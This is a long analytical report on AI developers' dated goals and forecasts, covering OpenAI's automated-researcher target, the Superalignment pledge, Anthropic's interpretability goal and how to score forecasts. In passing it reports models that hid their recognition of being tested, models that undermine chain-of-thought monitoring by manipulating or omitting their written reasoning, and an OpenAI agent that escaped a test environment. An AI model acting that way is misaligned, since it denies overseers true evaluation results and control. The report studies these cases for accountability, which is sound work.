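Readers most often praised how much information OpenAI published. Kahn called the September report "unusually granular", and Grendel1209 welcomed the detail in the November one despite doubting what it implied about research speed. They have a point. OpenAI could have reported only the 3.1 agent-workdays if it just wanted good publicity, but it also published the intervention rate, the gap between types of work and the warning about delegation, all of which make its achievement look smaller.

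Critics mostly objected to how the goal was graded. Gear Live noted that OpenAI's evidence was mainly about spending, and that its definition of an intern covered well-defined tasks under human direction that take a few days rather than a few months. Willison suspected that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI". He also said that coding agents had taken off at OpenAI in 2026 as they had for "pretty much everyone else". If so, rising use doesn't show that OpenAI had built an intern, because many companies without that goal would have seen a similar rise.

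OpenAI disclosed a lot about how its researchers use agents, but most of it doesn't show whether agents can do several days of research. The company appears to have reported what it could already measure instead of deciding in October 2025 what it would need to measure by September 2026.

### Terms for March 2028

OpenAI could easily repeat this with the automated researcher, since Altman made defining it part of the goal, as TechRadar reported. If OpenAI again gives its definition only when it announces the result, readers will have the same argument about a much more important claim.

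One way to make OpenAI's September description of the researcher checkable would be to compare 30 of the system's projects with 30 by experienced researchers. Each pair would start from the same broad area, such as detecting when a model is hiding information. The person and the AI would each choose a question, do about four weeks' worth of human research and write a paper. OpenAI could publish terms like these now:

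| | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Ability | Takes a project from choosing the question to finishing the paper, with half the projects in deep learning and half in alignment |
| Conditions | A supervisor spends at most two hours a week on each project and may stop unsafe work, but may not choose hypotheses, write code or interpret results. Both sides get the same computing budget for experiments, and OpenAI reports the cost of running the AI |
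| Level of success | Reviewers prefer the AI's paper in at least 12 of the 30 pairs |
| Date | All papers are with the reviewers by the end of 31 March 2028 |
| Judge | Outside specialists, whom OpenAI neither pays nor selects, and who don't know which paper is which |
| Evidence | Every paper, every human intervention and every abandoned attempt, with a visible mark wherever OpenAI removes a secret |

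The pass mark of 12 allows for luck. If the AI's papers were as good as the researchers', reviewers would prefer each one half the time, and the AI would pass about 90% of the time. If reviewers preferred its papers only 20% of the time, it would pass about 1% of the time. With only five pairs and a pass mark of two, this weaker system would pass about 26% of the time.

Specialists might recognise an AI's writing style, so an editor would have to put all the papers into a common format. The supervisors' time also needs a firm limit. Otherwise OpenAI could assign its best scientists to rescue weak projects, and the trial would measure the scientists' ability instead of the AI's.

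The human side would take 30 months of researchers' time. That is expensive for a university but not for OpenAI, whose median researcher was using agents in October at a rate of roughly $600,000 a year at list prices. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI won't want to publish its best ideas for training models. Outsiders could choose areas that are important but not commercially sensitive, but this wouldn't show whether the system could improve OpenAI's own models. Evaluators would need access inside the company to test that.

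OpenAI could also extend its current measurements to tasks of one to three days, one to two weeks and a month. For each task length, it should state how many sessions it left out as uncertain and let outsiders check a random sample of the classifier's decisions. OpenAI has renewed its proposal that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, and these measurements would be a good start. But EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave no date for its next update. Quarterly figures would let people see well before 2028 whether success on long projects was rising.

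If the unaided horizon kept doubling every four months from its October level, it would reach roughly 50 to 60 hours by March 2028. On the same simple curve, agents would then complete about a quarter of month-long projects without help. That is a long extrapolation, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI will have a system that completes some month-long research projects but fails at most of them. People will disagree about whether that is an automated researcher unless OpenAI has already set the pass mark.

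## What became of the deadlines set for safety research?

Developers have also set deadlines for research meant to keep AI under control, two of the best known being in 2027. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of being able to examine the internal workings of AI models and reliably detect most problems by 2027. Both goals were targets, which a developer can miss without breaking its word, but OpenAI also made a commitment when it promised computing power for the work.

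### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the problem was that existing training methods relied on people to judge an AI's answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. The company planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem.

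OpenAI would first have to make sure it could trust this researcher. The team planned to train it with help from other AI systems, which would evaluate answers too difficult for people to assess. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods detected them.

OpenAI's target was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which it called incredibly ambitious and not guaranteed to succeed. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety community that it had done so. Unlike with most AI milestones, people outside the company would therefore help judge whether it had succeeded. But a research community has no procedure for deciding such a question, and OpenAI didn't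 say how many sceptics it would have to convince.

In the team's main publication, from December 2023, the researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervise the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. GPT-4 learned from its supervisor's flawed answers but often did better than the supervisor, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was a promising start, but the problem is still open, and Anthropic's team of agents later worked on it too.

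OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, after ten months. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other and that OpenAI reassigned the about 25 remaining staff. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

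### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI had promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Leike at the time called this the largest investment in alignment ever made. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to that amount, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

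One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year. The source's three possible readings would then give the team these amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 units | 20 units |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5 units | 5 units |
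| Most of it at the end | 1 or 2 units | 14 to 17 units |

On the last reading, a team that got 1–2% in its first year would have been on schedule. The New Yorker's percentage may also use a different base. If it is a share of all of OpenAI's computing power at the time, and that had doubled since July 2023, 1–2% of the new total would be 2–4% of the old one. OpenAI could also point out that it promised the computing power to the problem, not just to one team, and that it expected many teams to contribute.

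These defences are hard to believe. OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet", and a company planning to use most of the pledged computing power in the fourth year would be unlikely to close the team in the first. The pledge was too vague to judge exactly, but the reporting suggests that OpenAI broke it as most readers, and apparently the team itself, understood it. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. It could still settle the question by publishing how much computing power it has spent on alignment since July 2023.

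Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike, thanking him and arguing for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones. That is a reasonable approach to the research, and other laboratories have since moved in a similar direction. But it doesn't explain why the team struggled to get chips, since experiments on real models need them too. Altman and Brockman also didn't say what would happen to the 2027 deadline.

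### Seven months before the deadline

OpenAI still intends to carry out much of the 2023 plan. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says the company's first priority is building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem." But OpenAI's target date for that researcher is March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment deadline for solving the problem it was supposed to help with.

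OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to check whether its models are aligned. A model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and people or other AI systems read that reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says this method is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve harder problems without writing any down.

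Pachocki also reports progress, and considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

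OpenAI will therefore probably miss the target. A breakthrough before July 2027 is possible, but the company would also have to persuade the field by then. Outside assessors could help persuade the field, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment and its monitoring from inside the company.

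### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Anthropic's goal concerns interpretability research. When a model processes text, each of its artificial neurons produces a number, called an activation. Researchers hoped to find neurons that each stood for one concept, but most seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

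Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes how researchers began to separate the concepts mixed together in a model's neurons. They trained a second network to find combinations of neurons that corresponded to clearer concepts, or "features", and identified more than 30 million in one Claude model. They then traced how features work together. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so 30 million would be about 3% of them.

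Amodei wrote in an essay that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His forecast in the same essay was much more cautious, saying he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two standards aren't identical, but he evidently didn't regard the 2027 goal as a safe bet.

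The goal has a date, although "by 2027" is ambiguous, but it doesn't specify what counts as a problem, how many problems count as "most" or who decides. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, but he didn't promise a number of staff or chips. Without a number, Anthropic would find it almost impossible to break this commitment the way OpenAI broke its 20% compute pledge.

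### What proved difficult and what worked

Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does basic science. The team used to concentrate on fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking it into parts and working out how they interact, but this has proved difficult.

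Part of the reason is that the need has become more urgent. Claude models have been involved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less about its reasoning from what it writes.

Translating a model's activations into text has proved easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being studied. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the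 original.

Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The two copies could in principle learn wording that helps rebuild the activation but misleads a human reader, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

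Anthropic hadn't met the 2027 goal by December 2026. Giving priority to near-term work could still bring the goal closer, because the goal is to detect problems, which researchers can do without knowing their causes or explaining everything in the model.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues announced that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, and were measuring progress on tasks they could test today. Two leading teams reached much the same view, which is some evidence that the original approach was harder than they had hoped, but their conclusions aren't independent because Nanda's team drew partly on Anthropic's work.

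Some researchers think the field gave up on fuller understanding too soon. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition because early image models had design flaws that made their later layers look incoherent. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of one such model are easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

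These results make a complete account of a model look more achievable. Shone and Dunlap did their work in an Anthropic programme, so the company hasn't closed off this line of research. But reading individual neurons is still a long way from telling whether a model intends to deceive someone.

### Why a clean result proves little

If a developer promises a high score on a mathematics test, outsiders can count the correct answers. Success in safety research is harder to check because it often means finding nothing wrong, which could happen because the model is safe or because the test is poor.

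Nanda and colleagues use an Anthropic audit to illustrate this. In Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers reduced the internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to 8%. Without a way to intervene inside the model, Anthropic could easily have taken the 0% as a success.

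A clean result means less when the method misses more problems. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a serious hidden flaw, and a scan detects 60% of such flaws with no false alarms. It catches 12 of the flawed models and misses the other eight, which pass along with the 80 sound ones, so a model that passes still has a 9% chance (8 in 88) of being flawed. If the scan caught 95% of flaws, the chance would be about 1% (1 in 81).

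To measure the detection rate, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. Anthropic has tried this by having one team plant a flaw in a model and other teams look for it. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise naturally in training, so this method could overestimate the detection rate.

Another approach would be to compare two methods on the same models, as biologists do when they estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose ordinary testing finds 30 problems and interpretability finds 20, including 12 of the 30 found by testing, or 40%. If those 30 are typical, interpretability has found about 40% of all problems, which would put the total at about 50. On these figures, Anthropic would not yet be detecting "most" problems. If both methods tended to miss the same problems, the true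 share would be lower than 40%.

OpenAI's 2023 goal is even harder to test, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Controlling today's models perfectly wouldn't show that OpenAI could control a superintelligence. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, made its tests of current models a second priority in 2026. It now mainly studies how such behaviour might arise in future systems, because tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", as it wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

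### Revised or abandoned?

A developer revises a goal if it gives its reasons and keeps working on the same problem with a new aim. It abandons the goal if it stops the work, or lets the deadline pass without mentioning it. Outsiders can look for several kinds of evidence:

| Public record | Suggests revision | Suggests abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the goal | Old and new versions, both dated | The old version is no longer mentioned |
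| Reasons | Research results that changed people's minds | None, or reasons unrelated to the research |
| Staff and computing power | Moved to a new approach to the problem | Moved to other work |
| Later reports | Progress measured on the same problem | Silence |

Google DeepMind's change looks like a revision, since the team explained its reasons at length and set out new ways to measure its progress. Anthropic's change of research priorities looks like one too. To revise its 2027 goal properly, Anthropic would have to state whether the date still holds and what test it will use. Outsiders can't see how many people and chips Anthropic assigns to safety work, and the company dropped METR's planned check on its computing power.

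OpenAI's case is more mixed. It disbanded the Superalignment team and apparently dropped the pledge and the deadline too, but it has continued to publish alignment research. Anyone who knew only about the team's closure would conclude that OpenAI had given up on alignment, and Pachocki's essay on its own might leave readers unaware that there had been a deadline.

Anthropic keeps better records of some of its other safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, a public archive of goals it has completed or substantially changed, with their original wording. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success. It declared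 the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounty results.

This was still a self-assessment, but the goal had a date and a clear standard of comparison, which shows that safety goals can be specific. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties in the comparison tested safeguards against biological weapons. There may be a good explanation for this difference, but few people would have known to ask for one if the archive didn't include the goal's original text.

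Safety deadlines also differ from other research deadlines because finishing before more dangerous systems arrive matters more than finishing by the set date. Amodei described a "race between interpretability and model intelligence". Safety researchers can finish two years late without much harm if developers hold back their most capable systems, but otherwise even research that meets its deadline could come too late.

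In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause in releases protects the public from a new model, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from using that model internally to build the next one.

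Altman and Brockman have since proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Under such a rule, late safety research would delay more capable AI instead of leaving it without safeguards. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first threshold should be or who would check the evidence, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

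## How accurate have developers' dated forecasts been?

The 2027 safety deadlines were targets, so missing one is weak evidence about how well a developer makes predictions. Some of developers' dated forecasts have now come due, and these are a better test. Company leaders have tended to expect new abilities somewhat too early, although OpenAI greatly underestimated what AI would discover in 2026.

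### How to score a record

Scoring a developer fairly requires a complete list of the dated forecasts it made in a chosen period, collected from interviews, testimony, filings and blog posts before the scorer looks up what happened. Someone who starts from the outcomes will mostly remember the forecasts that failed badly or came true spectacularly. The list counts repeated forecasts once and excludes targets such as OpenAI's intern goal.

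The scorer then writes resolution criteria and gives them to several judges, who work separately and ideally don't know who made each forecast. (Simon graded his own 1957 predictions.) The judges should also report how many forecasts they couldn't resolve. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its best systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", which nobody can measure. If scorers drop such statements without reporting them, a developer that makes two clear forecasts and twenty vague ones looks as careful as one that makes only the two clear forecasts.

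Registering forecasts in advance avoids much of this work and prevents anyone from choosing afterwards which questions to count. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to predict the year's benchmark scores, AI revenues, uplift and public opinion. The group registered its own forecasts for 2025 the same way.

A list of only failed forecasts can't give an accuracy rate, because the rate also depends on how many forecasts were made. Suppose a critic lists a company's ten failed forecasts. The company was right 17% of the time if it made 12 forecasts, and 90% of the time if it made 100. A company's list of only its successes has the same problem.

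AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes successes and open forecasts as well as failures. In September 2026 it counted one success among five settled forecasts. But it collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme and therefore more likely to fail. The list also changed, from 12 forecasts in the August issue to 11 in the September issue. One of the four failures was Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, although he had written only that "we may see" this.

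### Two measures of accuracy

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how close a stated probability came to the outcome:

> (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

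Forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by giving the probability they believe. Suppose someone correctly thinks an event is 70% likely. Answering 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while answering 50% gives 0.25. Answering 100% gives 0.30, because the score is 1 whenever the event doesn't happen.

Developers seldom state a probability, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark did in May 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he put the odds at "60%+" that some AI model would fully train its successor before 2029. If he meant 60%, his Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If he meant 90%, the scores would be 0.01 and 0.81, so a single number would have made his forecast easier to evaluate.

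The slippage ratio is simpler. It divides the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed for it:

> time taken / time promised

One way to measure a forecast's accuracy is to divide the time a result took by the time the developer promised. A result promised in 24 months that took 36 has a ratio of 1.5, and a ratio below 1 means the result came early. If the result hasn't happened yet, the time elapsed gives a minimum for the ratio. The forecast doesn't need to include a probability, but small delays raise the ratio sharply when the forecast is short. A result promised in one month that takes three has a ratio of 3, while one promised in ten years that takes 12 has a ratio of 1.2, despite arriving two years late.

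### Four forecasts in the original words

Amodei made the first forecast in this table at a public event, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs, and Musk posted his on X.

| Forecaster | Words | Made in |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", expected "in three to six months" | March 2025 |
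| Anthropic | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | March 2025 |
| OpenAI | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | November 2025 |
| Musk | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | March 2024 |

None of these forecasts includes a numerical probability, so anyone calculating a Brier score has to decide what probability "expect" means. If the event doesn't happen, reading "expect" as 55% gives a score of 0.30, while reading it as 95% gives 0.90.

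### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei was answering a question about jobs and didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's code. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, but a photo caption in the same article stated that it would be.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* about seven months after Amodei's forecast. It gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt and considered only code at Anthropic. Its estimates came from public statements and conversations with Anthropic employees.

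| What counts as "the code" | AI's share after about seven months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code written anywhere | No count, but almost certainly much less than 90% | Missed |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | About 50% | Missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Arguable |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Met, but a much narrower claim |

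Amodei said in autumn 2025 that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all the company's code, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was more troubled by this than by the original error, because journalists repeated the first statement and missed the correction.

AI's share of code kept rising, but executives' figures remained higher than the measured ones. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, according to Fortune (2026). Four months later, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%. Some of the difference comes from what each figure counts, but readers would judge the forecast's accuracy quite differently depending on which one they used.

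If the merged share was still below 90% in May 2026, the milestone takes at least 14 months instead of the forecast six, a slippage ratio of at least 2.3. Redwood Research had guessed 9 to 15 months, or a ratio of 1.5 to 2.5. It also interpreted Amodei's words as a probability of about 65% that the milestone would be reached within six months, which would give him a Brier score of 0.42. That is clearly worse than the score for answering 50%, but much better than the 0.81 he would get if he had been 90% sure.

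Verdicts also depend on the deadline used. The AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed because it uses the original date. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, revisited the forecast a year after Amodei made it. The blogger had expected to find it laughable, but concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of new code by then and that Amodei's main fault was being "too facile". Both verdicts seem reasonable. The forecast missed its date, but someone who had planned for AI to write most code within a year or so would have been better prepared than someone who had ignored it.

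### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is worded more firmly on its website than in the document it sent to the White House. The company writes "we expect" on the web page, but "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" in the submission (Anthropic, 2025). The submission's wording allows nearly a year more, and it would not be wrong even if powerful AI never emerged. In June, Clark (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027, which could be true even if nobody had built it by then.

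A few days after the submission, Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations a longer range. He expected AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do any remote work, in "two years, three years, maybe four", which put his latest date in 2029. If such AI arrives in 2028, Anthropic's web page will have been wrong and Amodei's forecast right, although they described much the same thing in the same month. Only Amodei's forecast came with a probability, which he put at 70% or 80%. At 75%, its Brier score would be 0.06 if the forecast came true and 0.56 if it didn't.

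In a later article, Redwood Research turned the forecast into a test. By its reading, powerful AI should be able to do three things almost without human help:

- carry out AI research at least as fast as people would
- do the remote part of scientific research at most companies and laboratories
- do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 would be clearly false if AI obviously had none of the forecast capabilities by the start of July 2027. The article put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6% and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. Measured by squared error, where lower is better, the 50% estimate will score 0.25 either way, while the 6% estimate will score 0.004 if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time and 0.88 if it does.

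The deadline hasn't passed, so the forecast is still open. Parts of the description have come true. Amodei's original essay included proving unsolved theorems, and Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, in November 2026. But AI still can't do all remote work. On 19 November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that it might be able to within a year if trends continued, or might not.

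Redwood Research also worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate what would have to happen first. By September 2026, AI would have to make research engineers about five times faster and finish most engineering tasks that take a person many months. In October, OpenAI's agents were completing 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Anthropic's agents may be better, but probably not by enough to close that gap. Interim forecasts like these are useful because they can show that a forecast is off track before its final deadline. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published none.

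The sceptical forecast underestimated the pace of progress in one respect. The article's late-2025 forecast, which extended METR's trend, was a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. METR found that Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, had already reached at least 16 hours.

### Very small discoveries

OpenAI's forecast for 2026 came true, but it was modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a slightly more efficient way to multiply certain small matrices in May 2025, six months before OpenAI wrote the forecast.

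The discoveries of 2026 were much bigger than the "very small" ones forecast. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. In September, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that formal validation of the result could take several years. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

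In the same post, OpenAI said it was "pretty confident" that it would have systems that could make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. The start of 2028 was then 26 months away. If the unit-distance result counts as such a discovery, the forecast was met in six months, a slippage ratio of about 0.23. If only a Millennium Prize problem counts, it was met in ten months (a ratio of 0.38), or in 12 months (0.46) if the September result doesn't hold up.

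The Brier score doesn't measure this excess of caution. If "expect" meant 90%, OpenAI scores an excellent 0.01 for the 2026 forecast because the event happened, and it would have scored the same if AI had produced only one trivial result. But someone who read "very small" as a description of the year ahead would have been badly surprised. A better forecast would have given a range for a countable result, such as the number of problems from a fixed list that AI would solve, so that a scorer could penalise both too much optimism and too little.

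### Musk's dates for AGI

In July 2020, Elon Musk told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024, he expected AI to be smarter than any single human "next year". The AI Forecast Ledger marks the 2024 forecast as missed.

The verdict depends less than one might expect on what "smarter" means. GPT-5, released in August 2025, couldn't store new long-term memories, which nearly everyone can do. AI wasn't ahead of every human even in school mathematics, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind only just reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad. The forecast allowed about 21 months, and nearly 33 had passed by December 2026, so the slippage ratio would be at least 1.5 even if AI became smarter than every human that month. If "probably" meant 70%, the Brier score is 0.49.

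Musk was much more cautious in October 2025, when he gave xAI's Grok 5 model a 10% chance of achieving AGI, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), a website that grades the "boldest" predictions. If Grok 5 falls short, he will have put 90% on the right outcome and will score 0.01. A list of his failed dates might still include this forecast alongside one that was wrong.

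### Did other forecasters do better?

Todd compared forecasts by company leaders, AI researchers, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) with 18 months of results. He found that leaders were slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters and the public most of all. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, a slippage ratio of 1 to 3. The late end of that range is a year's delay, which is quite a large error but matters less for most plans than being wrong by decades.

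Some of the other forecasts were off by decades. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI did so less than two years later. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most, but it reached 94% by September.

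Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He guessed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its older, slower rate. He also expected benchmark scores to keep rising by about the same number of points, so that if a score had gone from 2% to 4%, it would later go from 10% to about 12% in the same time. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the score would instead double again, from 10% to 20%. Doubling can't continue all the way to 100%, but it makes early progress on a hard test easy to underestimate.

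People who expected fast progress predicted benchmark results well over a shorter period. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through X or a newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
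| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were much worse at predicting AI's effects on the world. They could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges would have contained it. The actual share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue, where many forecasters were too sure of figures that were too low.

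The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the score for answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI had removed that category.

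The date of a forecast also affects its accuracy. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Comparing a chief executive's forecast from March with a survey answer from December would therefore favour the survey, regardless of who had better judgement.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of AI progress with the pace predicted in AI 2027, their 2025 scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence. Measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace (a slippage ratio of 1.5), and about 75% (a ratio of 1.3) by their July update. The result depends on the method of averaging, because the median of the individual predictions gave 84% in the first analysis. The scenario's forecast of AI company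 earnings was too low. It had the largest company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

Expertise hasn't consistently made forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, though the tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

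Older predictions were vaguer. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions were much like both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust a date given without an argument, but it doesn't show that today's forecasts are equally poor. Amodei's forecast about code had a six-month deadline and concerned something people could count, so he could quickly learn that he was wrong.

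### Few forecasts, closely linked

One of the five settled forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger succeeded, but five forecasts are too few to measure anyone's accuracy. Even if they were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

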